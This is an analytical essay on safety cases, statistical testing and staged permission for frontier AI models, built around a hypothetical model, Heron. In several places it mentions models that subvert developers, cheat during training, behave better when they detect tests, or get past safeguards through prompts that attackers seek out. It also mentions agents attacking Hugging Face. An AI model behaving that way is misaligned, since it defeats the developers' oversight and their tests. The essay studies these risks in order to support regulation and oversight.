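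For Heron, the scope might be one version of the model, which customers can use through an interface but can't download. The top claim might be that Heron will not give a novice substantial help in making a pathogen. The developer could argue that Heron isn't capable of giving such help, and support this with trials in which novices used it. If Heron is capable, the developer would need a different argument, perhaps that filters catch dangerous requests and that skilled attackers failed to get past them. This argument fails if someone steals the weights and runs Heron without the filters, so the developer would also need to argue that the weights are secure against theft.

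A real set of claims appeared in November 2026, when Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, agreed to assess OpenAI's models. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists four claims that Apollo will examine:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions
- strong tests and attacks do not bring out subversion
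- models have not attempted it during internal use
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it

These claims do not carry equal weight. If the fourth is false, the third is nearly worthless, since OpenAI could have seen no attempts because it was unable to recognise them. The second would also be weaker, since testers might miss the same behaviour. Such dependencies are easier to find when the claims are laid out than in 200 pages of test results.

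A safety case can follow the format and still make an unsound argument. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the contractor had left roughly 40% of the listed hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The people involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this.

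Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, attributes this kind of failure to confirmation bias. Engineers asked to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, so she would rather have them try to show that it is dangerous. She also points out that hardly anyone has collected data on whether safety cases work better than other methods of regulation. Their long use in industry is some evidence in their favour, but those industries can also draw on decades of accident data and well-understood physics, and the developer of a new AI model has neither.

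Doubts about the individual claims in a safety case also add up. If the case needs five independent claims to be true and a reviewer is 95% confident in each, the reviewer should be only about 77% confident that all five are true. The reviewer can also question only the claims in the case, which won't cover a hazard that nobody thought of.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

In August 2026 OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks, and the model can also learn to cheat. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites that incident among the reasons for stronger safeguards throughout training. According to Help Net Security's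 *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company wanted smaller runs and evaluations to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". This was a voluntary information threshold on training, which the company could lift at any time.

OpenAI proposed a more general rule on 28 September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would have to produce "structured safety documentation", ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because unexpected complexity emerges at each new level of capability.

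The choice of stage is sensible because once reinforcement learning is under way, the developer can save a copy of the partly trained model, test it, and use the results to decide whether to continue training.

The documentation would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main measures. Developers would repair training tasks that reward cheating. They would also measure how often models recognise that they are in a test, and stop work if this exceeded a set limit. They would use copies of the model to attack the sandboxes (closed computing environments) meant to contain it, and keep unalterable records of what agents do. A priority alert from a monitor would notify a person on call and could automatically pause the run.

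*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the journalist 卜, describes how OpenAI would use a dissent report to counter confirmation bias. Someone from another team would look for flaws in the safety case and give a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team would have to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the training run. Auditors would get enough access to check the claims. The company would also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if a new discovery, such as a security flaw, undermined the safety case.

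This is a better process than the one behind the Nimrod's safety case, because it gives somebody the job of disagreeing. But the guidelines let the reviewers decide what counts as adequate information. If the chief scientist would accept a 1% chance of an escape and the head of safety would accept only 0.01%, the veto allows the stricter view to prevail, provided the head of safety is willing to delay an expensive run and annoy colleagues. A firm with more relaxed reviewers could follow the same steps and approve almost anything.

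A dissent report is also less useful if its author holds back. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the handling of their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI denied that the decisions were about raising safety concerns and said that the three had violated policies on handling sensitive information, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The public record does not show who is right, but if employees believe the researchers' account, they may write milder reports.

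The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not internal use or release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before it moved to outside customers. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide thresholds that would require developers to show sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would concern whether a developer can reliably monitor its model. The common benchmarks would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, along with other evaluations. Shared benchmarks would make it harder for a lenient firm to set its own pass mark. They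 would still cover only part of the case for safety, since a model can cause serious harm even when its developer monitors it well.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose Heron's developer wants to show that the model rarely takes a destructive action, such as deleting a customer's files without permission. It runs *n* independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

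(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the developer can claim a failure rate below 1 in 100, and after 3,000, a rate below 1 in 1,000. A bound of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean trials (299,572 using the exact equation).

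The bound means that if the true rate were 1 in 100,000 or worse, the developer would have had at most a 5% chance of seeing no failures. The true rate could be much lower, since a model that never fails would produce the same result. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the developer needs roughly 474,000 trials to make the same claim.

Whether a rate of 1 destructive action per 100,000 tasks is good enough depends on how much people use the model. If customers give Heron 10 million tasks a day, it would take about 100 destructive actions a day. That may be tolerable if the typical result is a lost spreadsheet, but not if one in a thousand shuts down a hospital's network, which would happen about every ten days.

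If each trial takes an hour, the developer can run 300,000 of them in under two weeks by using 1,000 copies of Heron at once. Checking the results is harder. At ten minutes a trial, it would take people 50,000 hours, or about 28 years of full-time work for one person, so the developer will probably have another model grade the trials. If the grader detects only half of the failures, the real bound is twice as high, and the developer needs 600,000 clean trials to make up for it.

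The trials must also be independent. If the developer writes 300 scenarios and runs each one 1,000 times, it has 300,000 results but only 300 scenarios. It will know a lot about how Heron behaves in those scenarios, but for a new one, the results could justify a bound of only about 1 in 100. Even that assumes the 300 are a random sample of what customers do.

More trials can't fix a test that leaves out part of real use. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of Heron's real tasks lasts for weeks and gives the model live passwords, while every test task is short and uses fake ones. If Heron behaves perfectly on short tasks but does something destructive in 10% of the long ones, its overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. That is ten times the bound the developer's tests seemed to establish, and the developer could run another 10 million short tests without seeing a failure.

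If a share *s* of real use is unlike anything in the test, the developer has no evidence about that share and can't rule out that the model always fails there. The worst case for the overall failure rate is then roughly *s* + 3/*n*, and running more trials shrinks only the second term. To support a bound near 1 in 100,000, the tests must represent all but a tiny fraction of what people will do with the model, and a developer can hardly know whether the tests do before anyone has used it.

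OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on problems for a long time. During limited internal use, staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing evaluations had missed. Persistence was part of the problem, because a model that keeps working has more opportunities to do something unwanted. The existing evaluations may still have been good tests of shorter work. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, changed the training and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

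Misuse creates a larger gap. The 3/*n* bound applies to failures that occur at random, but an attacker chooses inputs to cause one. If one unusual prompt in a billion bypasses Heron's safeguards, ordinary customers may never type it, but an attacker can spend a month looking for it and then publish it. A model that can detect a test may also behave better during the test than in use. A regulator could reasonably treat 300,000 clean trials as good evidence about accidents in ordinary office work but almost no evidence about sabotage.

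### When a developer cannot rule out a danger

For some dangerous abilities, testers need to know whether a model can do something when a skilled person gives it the right tools and instructions, not how often it fails. One success shows that it can, but many failures may show only that the testers used the model badly. Developers therefore often report that they "cannot rule out" an ability.

OpenAI first classified a model on this basis in July 2025, with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a virtual computer. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sorts models by dangerous capability, defined "High" capability in biology as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card, its published safety report, that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but it treated the system as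 High and released it with the safeguards for that level.

In August 2026 OpenAI used similar reasoning about GPT-6 Astra, at the higher "Critical" level for hacking. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that preliminary results were strong enough that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. The company paused only the internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, monitored every use of the model as an agent, and continued testing.

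On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the suspicion, reporting that the model met the Critical threshold. Two days later the company released the model with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes. An information threshold would not have prevented the release, because the danger had already been found. Whether a safety condition would have prevented it depends on how good the protections were.

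A legislator could turn "cannot rule out" into law in two ways. The first would forbid release until the developer has ruled out the dangerous ability. This would have banned Astra permanently, however good its safeguards, because it had the ability. A weaker model could be barred for almost as long if the regulator took the words literally, since someone can always propose testing it with another prompt or a better tool. The second would require developers to treat a model as dangerous until they have ruled out the ability. This is close to section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act, because missing information leads to restrictions and the activity can continue within them.

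The second version is far more workable, and OpenAI's conduct in August suggests that a company can apply it within days. It should at least have stopped some careless work during the 25 days before the finding. But it can weaken the incentive to investigate. A developer that already has the safeguards for High could accept the label, skip an expensive trial with novices, and never learn whether its model helps them slightly or a great deal. Safeguards that are adequate for a model that helps slightly might be far too weak for one that helps a great deal. A statute could address this by giving the precautionary label an expiry date, after which the developer must either produce a finding, as OpenAI did for Astra, or reduce access to the model.

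The rule would also have to specify how unlikely a dangerous ability must be before a developer can rule it out. OpenAI assessed an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High rather than Critical, so it evidently treated Critical as ruled out for that model. Its August announcement gives no probability threshold. One developer might rule out an ability when its experts put the chance that the model has it below 10%, and another only below 0.1%. If the estimate were 3%, the first would treat its model as harmless in that respect and the second would tightly restrict it, yet both could truthfully claim to have followed the rule.

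## The argument for waiting and the objections to it

Tests take time, and while they run nobody gets the benefits of the model. A law that makes Heron's developer wait therefore needs some reason to think that the wait is worth its cost. The usual argument has five premises:

1. Some of the harm that Heron could cause would be irreversible.
2. Waiting would produce information about that harm.
3. The information could change the decision to release Heron.
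4. The delay would cost less than the harm it would prevent on average.
5. The developer is in the best position to produce the evidence.

The first four are an argument for waiting, and they depend on each other. If the developer would release Heron regardless of the test results, a year of testing would achieve nothing, however terrible the possible harm. The fifth concerns who should do the testing. Someone who rejects it could still support a bar while a public laboratory tested the model.

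### The value of keeping an option open

The economists Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), worked out the standard case for waiting by asking when to develop a piece of wilderness. A society can develop preserved land later, but it can't get the wilderness back after developing it. Preservation therefore has extra value if people may learn in the meantime what the wilderness is worth. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

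Suppose a dam would bring $100 million in benefits, after construction costs, but would destroy a valley. The valley is worth either nothing or $180 million, with equal probability, and a survey would find out which. On average the valley is worth $90 million, so building now has an expected gain of $10 million and looks like a good idea. If the government does the survey first, it will build only if the valley turns out to be worthless. It then has a 50% chance of gaining $100 million and otherwise loses nothing, for an expected gain of $50 million. Writing *x* for the value of the valley in millions and E for an average over the two possibilities, the value of learning is

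E[max(100 − *x*, 0)] − max(100 − E[*x*], 0) = 50 − 10 = 40

The government should therefore wait if the survey and the delay together cost less than $40 million. The calculation gives equal weight to gains and losses of the same size, so this conclusion doesn't depend on the government being especially cautious.

How far this applies to Heron depends on how the developer releases it. If anyone can download the weights, the release is permanent. If customers reach Heron through an interface, the developer can quickly switch it off, and so keeps much of the option to reverse the release. But if Heron has already given someone instructions for making a pathogen, the developer can't take them back. The first premise is therefore strong for open weights, but holds for only some of the harms from a model behind an interface.

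Delay can also cause irreversible losses. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy may be as permanent as the harm it prevents, for instance when a business has bought equipment that has only one use. With AI the losses can be more serious, as when a patient dies waiting for a treatment that Heron would have helped to discover. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to compare the two sides carefully, and it favours waiting only if the permanent losses from going ahead are larger.

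### When a year of testing pays for itself

Suppose releasing Heron is worth $10 billion a year to society, counting the benefits to users as well as the developer's profits. There is a 1% chance the model is dangerous, in which case its release would cause $5 trillion of harm. A test would delay the benefits by a year, at a cost of $10 billion.

Releasing Heron untested has an expected harm of 1% of $5 trillion, or $50 billion. If the test detects a share *d* of dangerous models, and the law keeps those models off the market, it prevents an expected *d* × $50 billion of harm. It is worth the delay if

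*d* × $50 billion > $10 billion

so *d* must be above 20%. Even a mediocre test that misses three dangerous models out of four would be worth a year's wait. In general, *d* must exceed *C*/(*pH*), where *C* is the cost of the delay, *p* the chance that the model is dangerous and *H* the harm if it is. Changing one number at a time gives very different answers:

| Change to the example | Expected harm without the test | Share of dangerous models the test must detect |
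|---|---|---|
| None | $50 billion | More than 20% |
| The chance of danger is 5% | $250 billion | More than 4% |
| The chance of danger is 0.2% | $10 billion | Even a perfect test only breaks even |
| The harm would be $500 billion | $5 billion | No test is good enough |
| A year's delay costs $30 billion | $50 billion | More than 60% |
| The test takes three months | $50 billion | More than 5% |

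The case for waiting depends heavily on the chance of danger, which is the number people know least about. Someone who puts it at 5% will want the test even if it hardly works, while someone who puts it at 0.1% will reject even a perfect test, and neither has the data to persuade the other. Making the test faster is a more promising way to reach agreement than debating that chance. A three-month wait costs only $2.5 billion, and a perfect test would be worth that cost as long as the chance of danger was above 0.05%.

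False alarms make waiting less attractive. Suppose Heron would be useful for ten years, so that blocking it permanently would cost $100 billion, and suppose the test wrongly fails 10% of safe models. These errors add about $10 billion to the expected cost of testing, so the test must now detect about 40% of dangerous models to be worthwhile.

The calculation also assumes that releasing Heron untested is better than never releasing it. With an expected harm of $50 billion and benefits of $10 billion a year, that is true only if Heron stays in use for more than five years. Developers often replace their models within a year or two. If Heron were replaced after two years, it would bring only $20 billion in benefits, and nobody should release it untested unless its shorter life also reduced the risk.

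### Whether waiting produces useful information

Waiting produces knowledge only if someone uses the time to investigate. Some information comes only from the activity itself, which is the main reason for permitting an activity in stages. Even a serious investigation can be inconclusive. Anthropic (2026) described such a case when it explained changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong argument that the risks were low, but the tests weren't enough for a strong argument that they were high either. Anthropic then supported an extensive laboratory trial. The results were still ambiguous, especially because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

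This counts against the second premise, at least in biology, because a test that usually gives an ambiguous result has a low *d* in the calculation. But part of the problem is that the study fell behind as the companies kept releasing models. A bar on newer models would have given the researchers time to catch up, which would have made the results current, though not necessarily clearer.

If every ambiguous result leaves the bar in place, a critic can fairly call it a permanent ban. The regulator can use the delay calculation to decide when to stop testing. Suppose a first year-long test would catch 60% of dangerous models, and Heron passes it. The expected harm falls from $50 billion to about $20 billion. Another year of delay would cost $10 billion, so it is worthwhile only if the next test would catch more than half of the dangerous models that the first one missed. If the second test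 catches 60% of those and Heron passes again, the expected harm falls to about $8 billion. That is less than the cost of a third year, so the regulator should allow Heron's release, even though it could still be dangerous. A real regulator wouldn't have such precise numbers, but each time it extends the wait, a statute could require it to name a specific test and the result that would end the bar.

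Information can also fail to change the decision because the people who hold it don't want to reach an inconvenient conclusion. Under Anthropic's old policy, a finding that a model had reached one of the higher danger levels could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* the company's view that this gave it an incentive not to make the finding. The same incentive would exist under a law, and it is the main weakness of the fifth premise. Heron's developer knows the model best and has the computers to test it, but it has the most to gain from a favourable result. In medicine, companies pay for the trials and the FDA reviews the data. An AI law could divide the work similarly, so the objection applies more to letting developers judge their own evidence than to making them produce it.

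### Lives lost to delay

Sunstein mainly objects that strong precaution "leads in no direction at all". A principle that forbids any step that might cause serious harm forbids both releasing Heron, which might help someone make a pathogen, and holding it back, which might deprive a hospital of a new treatment. Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so the principle rules them all out. People who find it helpful are presumably looking at only some of the risks.

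This objection doesn't apply to the argument for waiting as long as the argument keeps its fourth premise, because the calculation then counts the harm from waiting as well as the harm from going ahead. The objection may still apply to an actual information threshold. Article 4(1) of the Antarctic convention bars mineral activities without adequate information, however much the delay costs. A legislature that passes this kind of statute has to weigh the harms beforehand, when it decides which activities are dangerous enough to include.

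The best-known attempt to measure the losses from such delays concerns American medicines. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) studied the 1962 law that required evidence of a new drug's effectiveness, which was meant to stop people from wasting money on useless drugs. He estimated the waste the law avoided and compared it with the value of the effective drugs the law delayed or kept off the market. He measured that value mainly by consumer surplus, the amount by which buyers value a product above its price, but also used expert evaluations of drugs.

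The lost benefits were much larger than the savings. Peltzman estimated that the net effect was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. Companies introduced an average of about 42 new chemical entities a year from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile, he found that the law doubled the cost of developing a drug without reducing the proportion of new drugs that didn't work. The profile gives a net cost of $300–400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

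McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) disputed the study in a comment published in the same journal under Peltzman's title, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. Later researchers compared the United States with Britain and found that drug research had become less productive in both countries, though by a smaller amount in Britain. Regulation therefore probably explains only part of the American decline.

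Sales are also a flawed measure of a drug's value, because doctors can be wrong about what works. They were wrong about the heart drugs encainide and flecainide, and a calculation of consumer surplus would have included sales of both as a benefit. But the fast approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 supports Peltzman's general point, because a great many more people would have died on an ordinary timetable.

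Peltzman studied a requirement to prove that drugs work, so his estimate is weak evidence about the benefits of testing AI for danger. A customer who buys a useless AI model will usually notice within a week. Peltzman's evidence about the harm from delay is more relevant. People harmed by a bad drug can be identified and can sue, but people who die for lack of a good one seldom know that it was possible. Officials who hear only from the first group will tend to delay too much.

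Counting lives can easily change the result of the Heron calculation. American regulators value preventing one death at somewhat more than $10 million. If Heron would also save 4,000 lives in its first year, valued at $10 million each, the delay would cost $50 billion in total, and even a perfect test would only break even. But the deaths a dangerous Heron would cause should be valued at the same rate. $5 trillion is equivalent to 500,000 deaths, and the World Health Organization estimates that the Covid-19 pandemic led to almost 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. If a dangerous Heron would cause a pandemic of that size, the harm would be about $150 trillion, and the test would need to catch only slightly more than 3% of dangerous models. The regulator could also reduce the cost of delay by letting medical researchers use Heron under supervision while the tests continued.

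### Medicines-style approval and smaller developers

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examine whether the agency's methods would suit frontier models. They conclude that simply copying the drug system would work badly for AI, and they give four reasons.

One difficulty is that the product is hard to define. A drug is a fixed molecule, but Heron's developer may update the model every month, and a customer can connect it to tools that no one tested it with. Responsibility is also divided, because one company may train the model, another adapt it and a third put it to use. Carpenter and Ezell also point to deep uncertainty, in which people can't list the possible harms, let alone give them probabilities. That is also a serious problem for the delay calculation, because its 1% is then little more than a guess. Finally, the harm can spread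 beyond the users. A bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, so a trial with 200 patients limits the damage. But a trial of Heron with 200 users could affect millions of people if one of them used it to make a pathogen.

These objections are stronger against copying the FDA's procedures than against requiring information in advance. Because trials are hard to contain, it is more important to know something about a system's risks before the first outside user gets access. Carpenter and Ezell themselves leave room for approval regulation later, once regulators have learned from other AI rules and testing has improved.

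*Certified Safe*, which cites their work, is more favourable and advocates "earnest consideration" of approval regulation. But it lists three urgent priorities and four further steps that governments should seriously pursue before they apply such regulation to frontier models. It also notes that by May 2024 the FDA had approved over 800 medical devices that use AI. These approvals are only weak evidence that a regulator could assess Heron, because a device that reads X-rays has one job and a clear measure of success. By November 2026 one of the largest developers, Anthropic, supported part of the approach. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties, Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

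A company may support such rules partly because its smaller competitors can't afford them. Peltzman found something like this in medicines. According to Reason, the 1962 law reduced competition among drugs and so raised prices by $50 million a year. Testing might cost a frontier developer little compared with training. The wait is a bigger problem, because a large company can live on its existing products for a year, but a start-up with one model and eighteen months of cash might have to sell itself to that company before the tests are finished.

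A law can limit the damage to competition by covering only very capable models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests this approach when it recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens. The policy also allows a single analysis to cover a whole category of models, so that a developer need not start again at each release. Neither measure helps a start-up that is building a frontier model. It would still have to wait, because a pathogen made with the help of a small company's model is just as dangerous. Public money for testing, or a deadline for the regulator's decision, would reduce the damage to competition without weakening the standard.

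### Rivals who do not wait

If Heron's developer waits, another company may release a similar model. This does not necessarily weaken the case for waiting, because society would get the rival model's benefits as well as its harms. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a rival will release a model with exactly the same benefits and dangers as Heron. If that happens, holding Heron back costs society nothing and prevents no harm. In the other 40% of cases, the original calculation applies, with a delay cost of $10 billion and an expected harm of $50 billion. The test therefore still has to detect more than 20% of dangerous models for waiting to be worthwhile.

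The developer that waits, however, loses its customers to the rival, perhaps for good, so companies may refuse to wait even when waiting would be better for everyone else. Society also has reason to worry if the rival is more careless than the developer or uses the year to build a lead that nobody can close. A national law can make all domestic rivals wait, and a treaty might do the same for foreign ones.

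Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 is the best evidence so far of how this pressure affects a company that had promised to wait. Its original policy, from September 2023, was mainly a voluntary safety condition. Anthropic was to introduce stricter safeguards as its models reached set levels of dangerous ability, and to pause training or release if it could not. From October 2024 the policy also resembled an information threshold, because it required an affirmative case that a model was still far enough from the next danger level.

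Version 3.0 removed the general commitment to pause. Anthropic's main reason was that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one pauses while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also said that the ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade anyone else to act, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the later safeguards. For the last point, it cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

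Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as quoted by Futurism. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

Critics were angrier about the broken promise than about the new policy's logic. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argues that people had relied on the commitment and that dropping it makes it harder for companies to cooperate with each other and with governments in the future. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka thinks that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company accountable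 for breaking its promise.

The old promise also had exceptions. Under an earlier version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer reached a danger level first without equivalent protections. thezvi points out that Anthropic is now willing to reach that level first. Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use it as an excuse. They still prefer the change to a commitment that Anthropic would not have kept, partly because the company now publishes regular reports on the overall risk from its models.

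Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and the company activated the corresponding safeguards in May 2025. So a promise to wait can speed up safety work if the required safeguards are within reach, but it is much less dependable when keeping it might mean stopping for years.

Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model, or if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make strong arguments for their own safety. This is roughly what one would expect from a company that is willing to wait but afraid of its rivals. But a company that only wanted the revenue could have given the same explanation, and the conditions are so demanding that they may never be met.

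Its behaviour later in the year gives some indication of which it is. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. Scripps News reports that the company also delayed the early training of its next model from November to January, which gave it six more weeks for staffing and technical changes. It would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Amodei described the six weeks as a proactive step rather than a response to a particular danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

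*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei called the setbacks in launching models costly, but that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Investors may have expected the pause to cost little, or they may have liked something else in the announcement. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence and encouraging others to race too.

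In the spring, thezvi had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and significantly hurt itself by doing so. Six weeks is a real delay for a company in this market, but it is about an eighth of the year that Heron's developer would have to wait, and Anthropic chose when to pause and for how long.

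## Getting the information by permitting the activity in stages

A law that forbids an activity until people know its effects becomes a permanent ban if they can learn those effects only from the activity itself. This can happen with release as well as with training. Suppose a law barred Heron's release until a regulator knew how often the model harms its customers. The regulator couldn't find out until Heron had customers, so even an honest developer with unlimited money could never satisfy the law.

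Staged permission avoids this circle. The law allows a small version of the activity, someone measures the results, and the regulator uses them to decide whether to allow a larger version. At each step, the regulator needs only enough information to judge the next one. This works under three conditions:

- the small step is safe enough to take on existing knowledge
- its results predict what will happen on a larger scale
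- the regulator can withdraw permission, and doing so stops further harm

The second condition limits how fast an activity can grow. By the rule of three, if a developer sees no failures in *n* tasks and the next stage has *m* tasks of the same kind, the expected number of failures in that stage could still be as high as 3*m*/*n*. After 10,000 clean tasks, a stage of 100,000 could bring about 30 failures, and a stage of 10 million could bring 3,000. A regulator that can tolerate 30 lost spreadsheets but not 3,000 should let use grow tenfold at a time. This need not be slow, since three such steps lead from 10,000 tasks to 10 million. But if a single failure could be a catastrophe, no multiple is small enough, and the regulator needs another kind of evidence.

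### Clinical trials

A company that wants to try a new drug on people in the United States first tests it on cells and animals, then files an application with the FDA. The company may begin human trials after 30 days unless the agency objects. Under eCFR's *Phases of an investigation*, the trials generally have three phases, conducted in sequence but sometimes overlapping. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 80 people and examines how the body handles the drug and what side effects appear as the dose rises. Phase 2 tests the drug on up to a few hundred patients, and phase 3 on several hundred to several thousand.

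Each phase has to produce information that the next one needs. Phase 1 should yield enough to design valid phase 2 studies, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2001). Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the FDA's review concentrates on safety in phase 1, but in phases 2 and 3 it also considers whether the trials are likely to yield data that could support marketing approval. FDA's *new drug antibiotic and biologic drug product regulations part 3* discusses a power to halt a phase 2 or 3 trial whose design is clearly too poor to meet its objectives. The agency can therefore stop even a harmless trial if nobody would learn anything from it. An AI law could give a regulator the same power over a developer that gave Heron to 10,000 customers as "research" without measuring anything.

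Even the smallest step can cause serious harm. In London in 2006, six healthy men received the first human doses of an antibody called TGN1412. The dose was about 500 times smaller than one that had seemed safe in animals, but all six men suffered organ failure and needed intensive care. They survived. Staff had dosed them only minutes apart, so the last man received the drug before anyone could learn from the first man's reaction. Researchers now usually wait after dosing the first volunteer before they dose the others.

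Some side effects are too rare for any trial to find. If a drug kills 1 patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients will probably see no deaths from it. The FDA relies on reports from doctors and companies after the drug is on sale, and can withdraw approval, but by then a million people may have taken it and about 100 may have died.

### Genetically modified crops

Regulators have to worry more about whether they can reverse a step with plants than with drugs, because a plant can breed, while a drug mostly stays inside the patient. The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), which covers releases of genetically modified organisms into the environment, adopts a "step by step" principle in its preamble. Developers reduce containment and increase the scale of release gradually, and only if an evaluation of the earlier steps indicates that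 they can take the next one. No product may go on the market without satisfactory field tests in ecosystems that its use could affect.

A company with a new insect-resistant maize would first grow it in a sealed greenhouse, under separate rules on contained use. It would then seek permission for a small field trial, perhaps with a border of ordinary maize to catch pollen, and later for larger trials. Selling the seed requires another application under a different procedure, and monitoring afterwards, according to biosafety.be's *EU regulatory framework*. The risk assessment must cover indirect and delayed effects as well as direct and immediate ones.

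Indirect effects are a good reason to run large trials as well as small ones. In the early 2000s, British researchers planted about 60 fields for each of several crops, sowing half of each field with a variety genetically modified to tolerate weedkiller and the other half with a conventional one. The modified beet and oilseed rape had fewer weeds and insects than the conventional varieties, while the modified maize had more. These differences came from the weedkillers that farmers used on each crop, so a greenhouse test of the plants could not have found them. Similarly, a laboratory test of Heron can't show what customers will do with it.

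The European system also shows that a staged rule can come close to a ban if approval at the last stage is hard to get. European farmers grow hardly any genetically modified crops commercially, partly because data is missing and partly because, since 2015, governments have been able to refuse cultivation on grounds unrelated to safety.

### Deep-sea mining in 2026

Metal-rich lumps called nodules lie on the seabed in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico. The International Seabed Authority (ISA), created by the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, controls mining on the seabed outside national waters. It has issued 31 exploration contracts, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), but it has not finished its rules for extraction. A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026) reports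 that the ISA's council approved no extraction in March 2026 and left liability and environmental compensation unresolved. The annual session also ended without an agreement that summer.

More than 45 countries now support a moratorium on deep-sea mining, according to a WWF count reported in *Deep-sea mining* (blue News, 2026). They want to prevent mining until scientists have clarified its effects on the marine environment, which amounts to an information threshold. If the moratorium covered only mining, exploration could still supply evidence.

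Exploration can't supply all the information a regulator needs. A survey can identify the animals that live on a stretch of seabed, but it can't show whether they would return after mining. In 1989 German researchers ploughed a patch of the Pacific floor to imitate mining damage, and the tracks were still clearly visible in 2015. A small test also stirs up far less sediment than a fleet of machines working for 20 years. If harm takes decades to appear, the regulator must either make the stages last for decades or allow the next one before knowing how much harm the last one caused.

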